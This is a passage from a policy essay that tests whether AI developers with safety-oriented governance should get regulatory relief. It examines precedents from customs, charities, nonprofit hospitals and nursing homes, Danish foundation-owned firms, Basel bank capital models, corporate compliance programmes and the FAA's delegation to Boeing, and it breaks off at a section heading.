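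Customs has the same difficulty, which is discouraging because it is probably the most relevant of these precedents to AI. CBP created CTPAT to stop terrorists from smuggling a nuclear weapon or something similar into the country, and in 2008 GAO knew of no case in which anyone had used a container to do that. CBP therefore counts seizures of drugs and counterfeit goods. This is reasonable up to a point, because a gap that lets in cocaine might also let in a bomb. But the programme's main purpose is to prevent an event that has never happened, and after almost 25 years CBP cannot show whether the programme makes that event less likely.

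The reason for inspecting trusted firms less is also weaker in AI. More than 11 million seaborne containers arrived in American ports in fiscal year 2007, and every examination CBP skips for a trusted importer frees an officer to inspect cargo from an importer the agency doesn't know. There are only about five leading American AI developers, so a regulator could examine all of them closely. If it had too little expertise for that, it would do better to drop the less important checks for every developer than to exempt two trusted companies from important ones.

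If an AI regulator offered relief, the EU's new arrangement with its most trusted traders would be a better starting point than CTPAT. A developer could have fewer scheduled reviews if it gave the regulator continuous access to its test results, incident logs and security records. To avoid CBP's mistakes, the regulator would also need to decide in advance which incidents suspend the relief, and to test some approved developers' models as thoroughly as everyone else's. The relief would depend on conduct and be open to any developer.

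## Charities: a benefit tied to legal form

Charitable status is the closest precedent for relief that depends on a company's governance, because American tax officials consider who owns an organization and where its profits go, which customs officials and workplace inspectors largely ignore. A hospital that qualifies as a charity pays no federal income tax on its surplus, and its donors can deduct their gifts. A shareholder-owned hospital that offers the same treatment at the same prices gets neither benefit.

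The benefit is financial, though, and does not loosen any safety rules. A nonprofit hospital needs the same licence and faces the same inspectors as a for-profit one. If tax officials give charitable status to the wrong hospital, the public loses revenue, but the hospital must still follow the same safety rules. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's proposed preference in government contracts is closer to this kind of benefit than their proposal to review a company's safety tests less often.

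### The conditions

Most charities get their tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The main condition is that a charity may not distribute its profits to the people who control it. It may earn a profit and pay its staff, but it has to put any surplus back into its work. Hwang and Lund (2025) note in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a nonprofit therefore cannot have shareholders.

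The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, also applies two tests. The organisational test requires a charity's founding papers to limit it to charitable purposes and commit its assets to such purposes if it closes. The operational test requires the charity to spend its time mainly on charitable work and not on serving private interests. Even this benefit therefore depends on conduct as well as form, although the operational test can be quite loose in practice.

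Insiders could get around the ban on distributing profits by overpaying themselves, so the law taxes "excess benefits". Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $3 million for work worth $2 million. The executive has to return the extra $1 million and pay a tax of 25 percent of it, or $250,000. An executive who doesn't return the money in time owes a further 200 percent, or $2 million. Managers who knowingly approved the payment owe a smaller tax. These taxes fall on individuals, so an executive can't treat them as a business cost for the charity to absorb.

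Most charities also file a public annual return, Form 990, which covers their finances, directors and senior staff pay. Churches don't have to file, and very small charities send only a short electronic notice. A charity that has to file but doesn't for three years in a row loses its exemption automatically, without the IRS having to build a case first. Having to build a case slowed the Federal Reserve down at Silicon Valley Bank.

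Apart from these filings, charities receive little monitoring. A charity's directors owe it fiduciary duties, but few people have a reason to enforce them. Hwang and Lund report that state attorneys general, the official monitors, generally lack the resources and incentives to watch nonprofits carefully, and that the IRS concentrates on the tax rules. In a typical recent year, the IRS examined well under 1 percent of the returns exempt organisations file.

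State officials who do step in may have their own priorities. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company considered selling its stake to protect the finances of the school it exists to support. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. Residents of Hershey were outraged, and the state stopped the sale.

### Why buyers might trust a nonprofit

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published what is still the leading economic explanation of why nonprofit businesses exist. He argued that they solve "contract failure", in which buyers can't tell whether they are getting what they paid for. Nursing homes are a standard example, because residents may be too ill to judge their care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill.

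If a nursing home could save $1 million a year by employing fewer nurses without anyone outside noticing, the owners of an ordinary company could keep the savings. A nonprofit can't pay them out as profit, so its managers have less reason to make the cut, and a family that knows this may prefer a nonprofit home. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might be less efficient, for example by being slower to meet demand. The form therefore makes sense only where buyers value the reassurance more than the efficiency they lose.

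Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are not its developer's customers. The ban on distributing profits still gives them some protection, because people who can't pocket the profit from a rushed release have less reason to rush it. But in Hansmann's theory the nonprofit also wins business from buyers who value its restraint, and outsiders can't reward restraint this way because they aren't buyers. Customers may prefer the rushed model. A regulator that favoured nonprofits would in effect be choosing on the outsiders' behalf, and it would need evidence that the form makes developers more careful.

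A nonprofit can also harm outsiders for the sake of its mission. A charitable hospital might dispose of its waste cheaply so it can treat more patients. Directors at an AI company who believe their next model will cure diseases may be as impatient to release it as any investor.

Some scholars doubt that the theory works even for buyers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) argues that a nonprofit's managers also benefit from poor quality, because it takes less effort. It also argues that the form fails as a signal. Untrustworthy providers that are badly run give up even less by becoming nonprofits than trustworthy ones do, presumably because they had little profit to distribute, and this violates Spence's separating condition. Hwang and Lund cite an earlier empirical study by Anup Malani and Guy David that also argues against treating nonprofit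 status as a signal of quality.

Contract failure doesn't explain all of the nonprofit sector either. Hwang and Lund point out that foundations own the car-parts maker Mahle and the furniture company IKEA, whose customers can easily judge what they buy. They argue instead that a sincere purpose gives managers direction, motivates staff and encourages outsiders to hold the company to it. People believe in the purpose only if the company visibly gives up profit for it. Hwang and Lund therefore oppose mandatory corporate purposes, which they think would be less authentic. Generous regulatory relief might have a similar effect, since a company that is rewarded for adopting a structure gives up less by adopting it.

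### Hospitals and charity care

American hospitals are a useful test of whether legal form predicts behaviour, because nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals do much the same work. Bai, Zare and colleagues (2021) compared how much each type spent on charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for patients who can't afford to pay. They used hospitals' 2018 cost reports to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people.

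| Type of hospital | Number | Charity care per $100 of expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 2,709 | $2.30 |
| For-profit | 930 | $3.80 |
| Government | 1,024 | $4.10 |

At these rates, a nonprofit hospital with expenses of $500 million would provide $11.5 million of charity care, and a for-profit hospital of the same size would provide $19 million. Yet many people assume the tax exemption for nonprofit hospitals is meant to support charity care.

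Other research finds a smaller gap or none. The Lown Institute's *Are nonprofit hospitals contributing their fair share of financial assistance?* describes a 2020 study in which nonprofit and for-profit hospitals did not differ significantly on average. Among hospitals with at least 350 beds, for-profits spent a larger share on charity care, while among those with fewer than 100 beds, nonprofits did. This may partly explain why Bai and colleagues found a larger gap, since they added up all spending within each group, which gave the most weight to large hospitals, where nonprofits compare badly.

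Charity care is also only one way hospitals can serve people with little money. Many hospitals lose money on patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Newswise's *Study Suggests Misalignment Between Tax Subsidies for Nonprofit Hospitals* reports later work by Bai and others, which found that these losses came to 2.51 percent of expenses at nonprofit hospitals and 2.53 percent at for-profit ones in 2019.

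*The Estimated Value of Tax Exemption for Nonprofit Hospitals*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the value of the exemption at about $28 billion in 2020. KFF also cites a study that compared the exemption with the benefits each hospital provided to its community between 2011 and 2018, such as training health workers. The exemption was worth more than the benefits at 19 percent of nonprofit hospitals. When the researchers counted only the benefits beyond what for-profit hospitals provide, the share rose to 39 percent.

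Nonprofit hospitals do better on some other measures. According to the Center for American Progress' *Policies To Hold Nonprofit Hospitals Accountable*, they are more likely to offer services that earn little, such as burn units, high-level trauma care and obstetrics. Their operating margin was 4 percent, compared with 13 percent at for-profit hospitals. They also seem less likely to close. In research that Hwang and Lund cite, about 0.2 percent of nonprofit hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.9 percent of for-profit hospitals.

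None of these studies randomly assigned hospitals to a type of ownership. For-profit hospitals may give more charity care because they are in places where more people lack insurance, and nonprofits may run burn units because many are old teaching hospitals. The comparison still matters for policy because the tax exemption goes to actual hospitals, not to hypothetical ones in matched neighbourhoods.

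The weak link between the exemption and charity care may reflect the law, which doesn't require nonprofit hospitals to provide any particular amount. Bai and colleagues told Newswise that hospitals have little incentive to provide more charity care when doing so has few consequences for them. They recommend ranking hospitals publicly, and suggest that Congress could align the exemption more closely with the care hospitals provide, which would make the exemption depend more on conduct.

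### Nursing homes and quality

Hansmann's theory predicts that nonprofits will skimp less on quality that buyers can't see. Nursing homes are a better test of this than charity care. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009) published a review of the research in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and pooled the results for four measures of quality. A ratio above 1 means that nonprofit homes had more of what was measured than for-profit homes.

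| Measure | Ratio, nonprofit to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Deficiencies found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four ratios favour nonprofits. The first two are statistically significant, but the other two are compatible with no difference. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, a later article on how far such evidence can support a change in policy, adds a count of the individual studies. Every statistically significant result favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the 82 studies and for-profit homes in three.

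This is the best evidence for the first premise, and it comes from a setting where Hansmann expected legal form to matter. However, owners choose a home's form, and nonprofit and for-profit homes may differ in other ways that affect care, such as price. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, used the compulsory quality audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes scored lower in five of six quality categories but also charged about 10 percent less, so some of the gap may reflect what residents paid for. Residents may differ as well, since families who visit often and watch the staff closely might favour nonprofit homes.

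Inspection deficiencies are the measure that matters most to a regulator. If inspectors find ten deficiencies at an average for-profit home, the pooled ratio implies nine at an average nonprofit, and the true difference could be zero. A regulator that stopped inspecting nonprofit homes on this evidence would miss nearly as many problems per home as if it had stopped inspecting for-profit ones. The *BMJ* review cautions that many factors may influence the relationship between ownership and quality at an individual home. There are only five leading American AI developers, so a regulator would have to judge each one individually, and a small difference between averages would be of little help.

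### Companies owned by foundations

Nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes have no investors, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. The Danish companies that McDonnell and Rozenshtein cite are closer to these AI companies. In Denmark, a founder often leaves a controlling stake in a company to a foundation, which is a nonprofit with its own board. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that such foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations, including Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Other investors can own and trade shares in a foundation-controlled company.

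A foundation's directors usually choose their own successors and receive fixed pay, with no shares or bonuses tied to the company's profits. Danish law makes the founder's gift irrevocable, and the foundation must publish annual reports and accept government supervision. Supervisors can reduce directors' pay if it is excessive, though they rarely have. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues find in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that foundations keep their companies much longer than other owners do. Foundation ownership is a much stronger commitment than a board that managers can abolish next year.

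Foundation-owned companies do well, although economists would normally expect them to do badly because nobody in charge gains personally from good results. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, matched listed companies under foundation control with others of similar size in the same industry, using data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies were more profitable relative to their assets and had higher market valuations. Investors also reacted better to their acquisition announcements, which is a good sign because managers without strict owners tend to overpay for other companies.

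Schröder and Thomsen do not conclude that foundation ownership is better, because founders who choose it may have unusual companies to begin with. Several of the foundations they study, including Carlsberg's, paid for the research. Among foundation-owned companies, publicly traded ones invested less and were less profitable than those that stayed private. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings may weaken the foundation's long-term commitment. This finding matters for any developer that combines a controlling trust or nonprofit with outside shareholders.

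Good financial results show that a company can survive under a nonprofit owner, but not that it treats outsiders well. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), by the same two economists, compares companies' environmental, social and governance scores from 2003 to 2020. Foundation-owned companies scored higher, particularly on the environmental and social parts, and committed to larger emissions cuts after the Paris climate agreement. Emissions harm people who never bought anything from the company, so this is the nearest thing to evidence on the kind of harm that concerns an AI regulator. But such scores reflect policies and disclosures as well as results, and companies may not meet their commitments to cut emissions.

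The Danish foundations also have a different purpose from the bodies that control AI developers. Danish law doesn't require them to have a charitable purpose. Hansmann and Thomsen quote as typical the charter of the Hempel Foundation, whose first purpose is to secure the continuation and development of the company, and which gives to charity only once it has done so. A safety-oriented structure is instead supposed to stop the company from doing something profitable when it would be dangerous.

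Hansmann and Thomsen's main result makes this difference more important. They studied 110 Danish companies and scored each foundation on how far its governance led its directors to think like owners and focus on the company's performance, especially profits. Companies whose foundations scored higher did better. This suggests that the details of governance matter more than whether a nonprofit has control, which is encouraging for anyone designing a safety board. But the design that worked focused directors on profit, and there is no similar study of designs that focus them on safety.

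American tax law also discourages the arrangement. Since 1969 it has generally barred private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of the voting shares in a business. The trust that controls Hershey is one of the few such arrangements left. If Congress wanted to reward foundation control of AI companies, it might first have to relax this rule.

### Whether anyone reads the documents

Even a meaningful legal form is useful to a regulator only if the regulator checks that an organisation has it. The IRS once asked every applicant for charitable status to send in its founding documents. In early 2014, with a large backlog, it began accepting applicants' own statements on some points instead. That July it introduced Form 1023-EZ for organisations that take in no more than $50,000 a year. The form relied entirely on applicants ticking boxes to declare that they met the rules.

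According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2020), an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, the IRS decided about 45,000 applications for charitable status in fiscal year 2013 and approved 84 percent of them. In 2014, the IRS decided about 100,000 and approved 94 percent.

The office then checked a sample of approved organisations against their founding documents four times, in the same 20 states each time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of the Extent to Which the IRS Continues to Erroneously Approve* such applications gives the share that failed the organisational test.

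| Year of study | Approved organisations that failed the test |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% |
| 2016 | 26% |
| 2017 | 42% |
| 2019 | 46% (159 of 347) |

One organisation's stated purpose was to give financial assistance to "family members with mental health illness", and its articles named no charitable purpose, as anyone who read them could have seen. In 2018 the IRS added a field to the form for a short description of the applicant's mission, but the error rate in the next study was the highest of the four. The office recommended that the IRS read every applicant's founding documents and look at its website, but the IRS adopted neither recommendation.

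The IRS's own checks gave similar results. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS approved 95 percent of short applications overall but only 77 percent of those it selected for a closer look. In fiscal year 2017, the IRS examined 1,182 randomly chosen organisations that it had already approved on the short form. The law firm Wagenmaker & Oberly (2018) reports that only 49 percent needed no change to their documents. The firm concludes that the rest did not qualify, although some may have needed only a minor amendment.

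Many of these failures were probably innocent. In the 2015 study, 23 percent of organisations lacked an adequate clause on what would happen to their assets if they closed. A volunteer could easily forget this clause, but it keeps a charity's money from ending up with its founders. About a third of the 15,000 organisations that the IRS approved on the short form in 2014 had lost their status by May 2018 because they didn't file returns, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service.

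An AI regulator would not have the IRS's excuse for relying on attestations. The IRS was dealing with tens of thousands of tiny organisations, and a mistake about one of them costs the government little. A regulator could read every governing document of five frontier developers in a few weeks. But the IRS's experience shows that a test based on documents can fail because nobody reads them, and that an agency may leave the problem in place even after its own watchdog has measured it four times.

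### A ban on payments and a duty to balance

This evidence gives the first premise rather weak support. Nonprofit nursing homes are somewhat better on average, perhaps partly because of their legal form. Nonprofit hospitals give no more charity care than their rivals, though they keep more unprofitable services open. Foundation-owned companies seem to treat outsiders at least a little better. These differences are modest, and they concern organisations that cannot distribute profits to the people who control them.

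Even this limited support doesn't extend to PBC status, because a PBC may pay all its profit to shareholders. If its directors release a model too early and the model sells well, the shareholders get richer, and so do any directors and managers who own shares. McDonnell and Rozenshtein observe that a benefit corporation can use public benefit as a pretext, and that its statements of purpose, duties and disclosures will do little to prevent this.

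Violations of the ban are also easier to prove than violations of the PBC's duty to balance interests. A payment to an insider has a date, an amount and a recipient, and the excess-benefit tax lets officials punish the recipient. PBC directors who neglect their duty can record a discussion of public benefit in the minutes and then do what they had already planned. It is also easier for a company to stop being a PBC than for a charity to become an ordinary business. xAI gave up its PBC status, whereas a charity making that change can't give its accumulated assets to new owners for free.

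However, the ban applies to OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly. Both businesses have investors, and neither is itself a charity. OpenAI's Foundation may not distribute profits to its directors, but its stake gives it more to spend on good causes when the business does well. The ban also doesn't change the incentives of executives and engineers who own shares in the business and help decide when a model is ready for release.

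## Gaming, paper compliance and false reassurance

Schemes that reward firms for a good status can fail through gaming, paper compliance or false reassurance, and a safeguard against one may not help with the others. Gaming occurs when a firm changes what the regulator measures without changing the risk that the measure is meant to indicate.

Suppose a regulator reviews an AI developer's safety tests less often if most of the developer's directors are independent of management. The developer could game this rule by appointing the chief executive's old friends, who meet the written definition of independence. It could comply on paper by appointing real outsiders but showing them the test results only after each launch. Even an honest developer, whose outside directors read every result before launch, could give the regulator false reassurance. Any board occasionally misjudges a result, and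 if the regulator has stopped checking because the board is so good, nobody catches the mistake.

| Failure | Who is mainly at fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | The firm | Measuring the risk independently and comparing the results |
| Paper compliance | The firm, and officials who accept the structure without asking what it does | Looking for decisions that the structure changed |
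| False reassurance | The regulator | Examining some favoured firms as thoroughly as the rest |

False reassurance often follows from gaming or paper compliance, but it can also follow from a rating that nobody manipulated. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners reviewed liquidity only lightly because they had rated it so highly.

### Banks that measured their own risk

The best-documented case of gaming concerns bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it than regulators want. Under the first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, a loan to almost any company required €8 of capital for every €100 lent, however risky the borrower. This gave banks a reason to favour risky borrowers, who pay more interest.

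The second set of Basel rules, which Germany began to apply in 2007, was meant to fix this. A bank could now use its own statistical model, if supervisors had approved it, to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A formula in the rules then turned the estimate into a capital requirement. The table shows the requirement for a typical loan to a large company, assuming that the loan has two and a half years to run and that the bank would lose 45 percent of it in a default.

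| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital for each €100 lent |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | €3.96 |
| 0.5% | €5.57 |
| 1% | €7.39 |
| 2% | €9.19 |

A bank that reports a 1 percent default risk as 0.5 percent cuts its capital requirement by about a quarter. On €10 billion of such loans, it needs roughly €180 million less capital, although the loans are no safer.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual German loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

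An earlier working paper by the same three economists, also titled *The limits of model-based regulation*, measures the error. German banks adopted the new approach in stages, so the economists could compare loans made under it with other loans. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and caused larger losses, even though the rules treated them as less risky. They also had higher interest rates, which suggests that the bankers knew about the risks missing from the models.

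In Germany, banks' models underestimated risk more when the banks had more to gain from it. The financial crisis that began soon after the rules took effect could have made any model look too optimistic, but honest errors should be about the same size however much a bank gains from them. Errors that grow with the gain are the clearest sign of gaming, and a regulator can look for them only if it knows both the true risk and what each firm stands to gain.

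Supervisors' approval of the models did not prevent the problem. Building a model involves many defensible choices, such as which years of data to use and how to group similar borrowers, and a bank can keep picking the ones that reduce its capital. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the three economists reported that the total credit risk of financial institutions had increased, although the reform was meant to reduce it. They argued for simpler, more transparent rules.

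Regulators kept the models but limited how much a bank could gain from them. In December 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, agreed on a floor. A bank that calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models must use a figure of at least 72.5 percent of what a standard method would give. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025.

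If the standard method requires €8 of capital for each €100 lent, the floor is €5.80. A bank whose loans all carry a true risk of 1 percent should hold €7.39. If it reports 0.25 percent, the floor raises its capital from €3.96 to €5.80, which takes away more than half of what it had saved. If it reports 0.5 percent, the floor raises its capital only from €5.57 to €5.80, and it keeps most of the saving. A floor therefore limits extreme gaming but does little to stop moderate gaming. It also raises the requirement for a bank that reports these low risks accurately.

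McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest giving a preferred developer more leeway in designing its safety tests, which would put it in much the same position as these banks. The developer would decide which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to elicit them, and what score counts as a pass. Even if each choice were defensible, the overall result could still be far too favourable. Economists caught the German banks because thousands of borrowers went on to default or repay, but an AI regulator would have no such record of outcomes for checking a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

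### Judges and grievance procedures

After Congress banned discrimination at work in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, many American employers set up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, and began citing them in court. If an employee claimed that a manager had refused her a promotion because of her sex, the employer might reply that it had a fair evaluation system and a complaints procedure. That is good evidence against her claim only if the procedure sometimes overturns a manager's decision.

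*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 to find out whether judges made this distinction. It separated three ways a judge might use a structure: only mentioning it, treating it as relevant, or inferring from its presence that the employer had not discriminated. The third, which the paper calls deference, became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power, or when the legal claim depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe.

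Edelman and colleagues call the underlying process "legal endogeneity". Employers respond to a vague law by creating structures that look like compliance. Managers and personnel staff come to treat these structures as compliance itself, and eventually judges do too, so the regulated organisations help set the standard by which courts judge them. Something similar could happen with AI. The statutes are new, few officials know what good governance of a frontier developer looks like, and the existing trusts and safety committees are the obvious models for a list of preferred structures.

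*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, by Linda Krieger, Rachel Best and Lauren Edelman, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges uncritically used the presence of a structure, such as a grievance procedure, in deciding whether discrimination had occurred. The comparison doesn't show how many of the losing employees should have won. A judge who already favours the employer may cite its grievance procedure as a convenient reason, and some employers with good procedures presumably do discriminate less. Either way, judges should still ask whether the procedure works.

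The Supreme Court made some of this credit official in 1998. It ruled that an employer can escape liability for certain kinds of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. This legal relief depends partly on internal procedures. The reasonable-care condition is supposed to exclude empty ones, but whether it does depends largely on how closely the judge examines them.

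Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argues that the problem extends well beyond employment. American environmental, securities, health care and other law also reduces or removes liability for organisations that can show they have an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec finds little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not, and concludes that many may be window-dressing.

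The reasoning resembles Spence's. Courts and agencies can't easily tell a working compliance programme from a cosmetic one. If a working programme costs $5 million a year, a cosmetic one costs $1 million and both earn the same reduction in liability, a company that cares only about money will buy the cosmetic one. The cosmetic programme may do harm as well as waste money, because the reduced liability weakens the company's reason to prevent misconduct.

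### Eleven discounts in thirty years

Federal criminal courts can also reward compliance programmes, but they have hardly ever done so. Since 1991, judges have had sentencing guidelines for setting fines for convicted organisations. The judge works out a base fine from the seriousness of the crime, then multiplies it according to a culpability score. An organisation starts with five points and loses three if it had an effective compliance and ethics programme. With a base fine of $10 million, reducing the score from five to two lowers the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million, a 60 percent discount.

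*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a review for the US Sentencing Commission, counts the organisations that received this credit from fiscal year 1992 to 2021.

| Group | Organisations |
|---|---|
| All organisations sentenced | 4,946 |
| Those whose fines judges set under the guidelines | 2,421 |
| Those known to have had any compliance programme | 398 |
| Those that received credit for an effective programme | 11 |

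The 2,421 organisations are the fairest comparison because the fine guidelines don't cover environmental offences and several other common crimes, but even among them, fewer than one in 200 received the credit. The number has not risen since. In fiscal year 2025, judges credited one of 36 organisations, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

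At first sight, criminal judges seem much stricter than the judges in the discrimination cases. They have the advantage of knowing, when they assess a programme, that it failed to stop at least one crime. The guidelines also make the credit hard to get if senior people took part in the offence or the organisation delayed reporting it. Managers' involvement in a crime, or tolerance of it, raised the culpability score of 58 percent of the organisations sentenced under the fine guidelines.

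The eleven successful organisations don't look like models of compliance, however. Seven had received higher scores because managers took part in or tolerated the crime, and none of the eleven had reported its crime to the authorities. Six had fewer than 50 employees. Grilli and colleagues could not describe the programmes in detail because the court reports did not.

The tiny number doesn't show that compliance programmes rarely work, because a company whose programme prevents crimes never reaches a sentencing judge. Prosecutors filter out more cases. Since 1999 the Department of Justice has told them to consider a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it, and a good programme may lead them to defer prosecution. Much of the reward for these programmes may therefore lie in charges that prosecutors never bring, which don't appear in sentencing statistics.

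Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective programme may contribute to prosecution, since about 90 percent of the sentenced organisations had no programme at all. That inference is also weak, because 70 percent of these organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have formal programmes whether or not they break the law. The fine reduction also gives small firms little incentive to set one up. The median fine was $100,000, so a 60 percent discount would save $60,000, which would not pay for a compliance officer for long.

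The department's guidance to prosecutors gives a more useful test than the sentencing figures. Under it, prosecutors ask whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. A cosmetic programme can pass if it is judged only on its design. Whether a programme works is easier to judge after a crime, when investigators can trace who received a warning and what they did with it. An AI regulator deciding whether to grant relief would have to judge this before anything had gone wrong.

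### When companies kept their promises

Krawiec's argument may be too pessimistic, because under some conditions companies do carry out promises that they could have left on paper. Since 1995 the EPA, which also ran Performance Track, has had an Audit Policy that waives or reduces penalties for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined whether industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 went on to comply better if they had committed to self-policing.

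Some facilities followed through on their commitments to self-regulate. They were more likely to do so when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's own motivation to behave well but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

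The result about surveillance is a problem for governance-contingent relief. If companies keep their commitments when inspectors are watching, a regulator that rewards a commitment with fewer inspections removes one of the conditions that made it credible. Relief that did not reduce inspections, such as shorter reports or a preference in government contracts, would not have this effect.

The result about threats is more favourable to McDonnell and Rozenshtein. A developer that adopts a safety-oriented structure voluntarily may take it more seriously than one that does so under pressure, which counts against making a structure compulsory. But Short and Toffel studied threats, and a generous reward could also attract companies with no real interest in safety. Inspectors don't choose facilities at random, so heavily watched facilities may have differed from others in ways the study could not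 fully account for.

The disclosures may also make the policy look more effective than it is. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations that companies reported under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations tended to be minor, and they more often concerned paperwork and less often emissions. A company can earn a reputation for candour this way without giving up anything important. This is a reason to be cautious about counting an AI developer's voluntary incident reports in its favour without looking at what they contain.

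### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

In aviation, a regulator relied so heavily on a trusted company that it lost track of what the company was building. A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA has long authorised some of the manufacturer's own employees to check parts of the design on its behalf, and in 2005 it reorganised this system, giving companies such as Boeing more authority. Boeing paid its authorised employees, even though they were supposed to represent the FAA.

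Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had not told pilots that it existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, explains how the FAA came to certify the aircraft.

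Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor, because a new safety-critical system would have drawn more FAA scrutiny and might have required more pilot training. According to a June 2013 internal email, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, and one of the employees who represented the FAA agreed. In 2016 one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. Both problems later contributed to the crashes, but nobody relayed the concerns to the FAA.

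Boeing also did not disclose that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result.

Boeing deserves much of the blame. In a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But the FAA already had reason to doubt the people it relied on. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations into Boeing, which found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing. In the settlement that followed, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in the programme would no longer advocate for the company. Boeing's representatives still continued to certify the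 737 MAX.

The inquiries disagree about how much delegation itself was to blame. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective and worth keeping. Its case has some support, since flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated this work. The House committee's staff concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had captured the agency. The staff studied only Boeing's programme, so their findings may not hold for other manufacturers.

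The House committee notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the regulations. If it did, the FAA could have confirmed that Boeing followed every procedure and still not known that the aircraft was dangerous.

### How delegation wears down knowledge

A regulator that delegates a review saves the time it would have taken but loses what its staff would have learned from doing it. Suppose an agency reviews 100 aircraft systems a year, and an engineer has to work through five a year to stay expert. The reviews keep 20 engineers in practice. If the manufacturer takes over 80 of them, the remaining 20 reviews keep only four engineers in practice. Those four must judge whether the manufacturer is handling the other 80 properly. If they decide it isn't, the agency has to train more engineers before it can take the work back.

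An agency usually delegates routine matters and keeps the dangerous ones, but it also begins to depend on the company to tell it which are which. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to a familiar function, so the FAA had little reason to examine it. Boeing then made the software more powerful and extended it to low speeds without key FAA staff knowing. After the crashes, the FAA convened a panel of aviation authorities from several countries. The panel found in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

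In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 43 percent said the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 54 percent said so, and 56 percent believed outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Career officials also told the House committee about cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing over specialists who had judged one of its designs potentially unsafe. Specialists who expect their managers to overrule them have less reason to look for problems, so the agency can lose the benefit of their knowledge while still employing them.

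An outsider would have had trouble noticing any of this before 2018, because the FAA still issued certificates and Boeing still submitted the required documents. False reassurance is typically this hard to detect. Gaming and paper compliance leave something misleading in the firm's records that an auditor might find, but here an auditor would have had to examine the regulator.

### What the FAA took back

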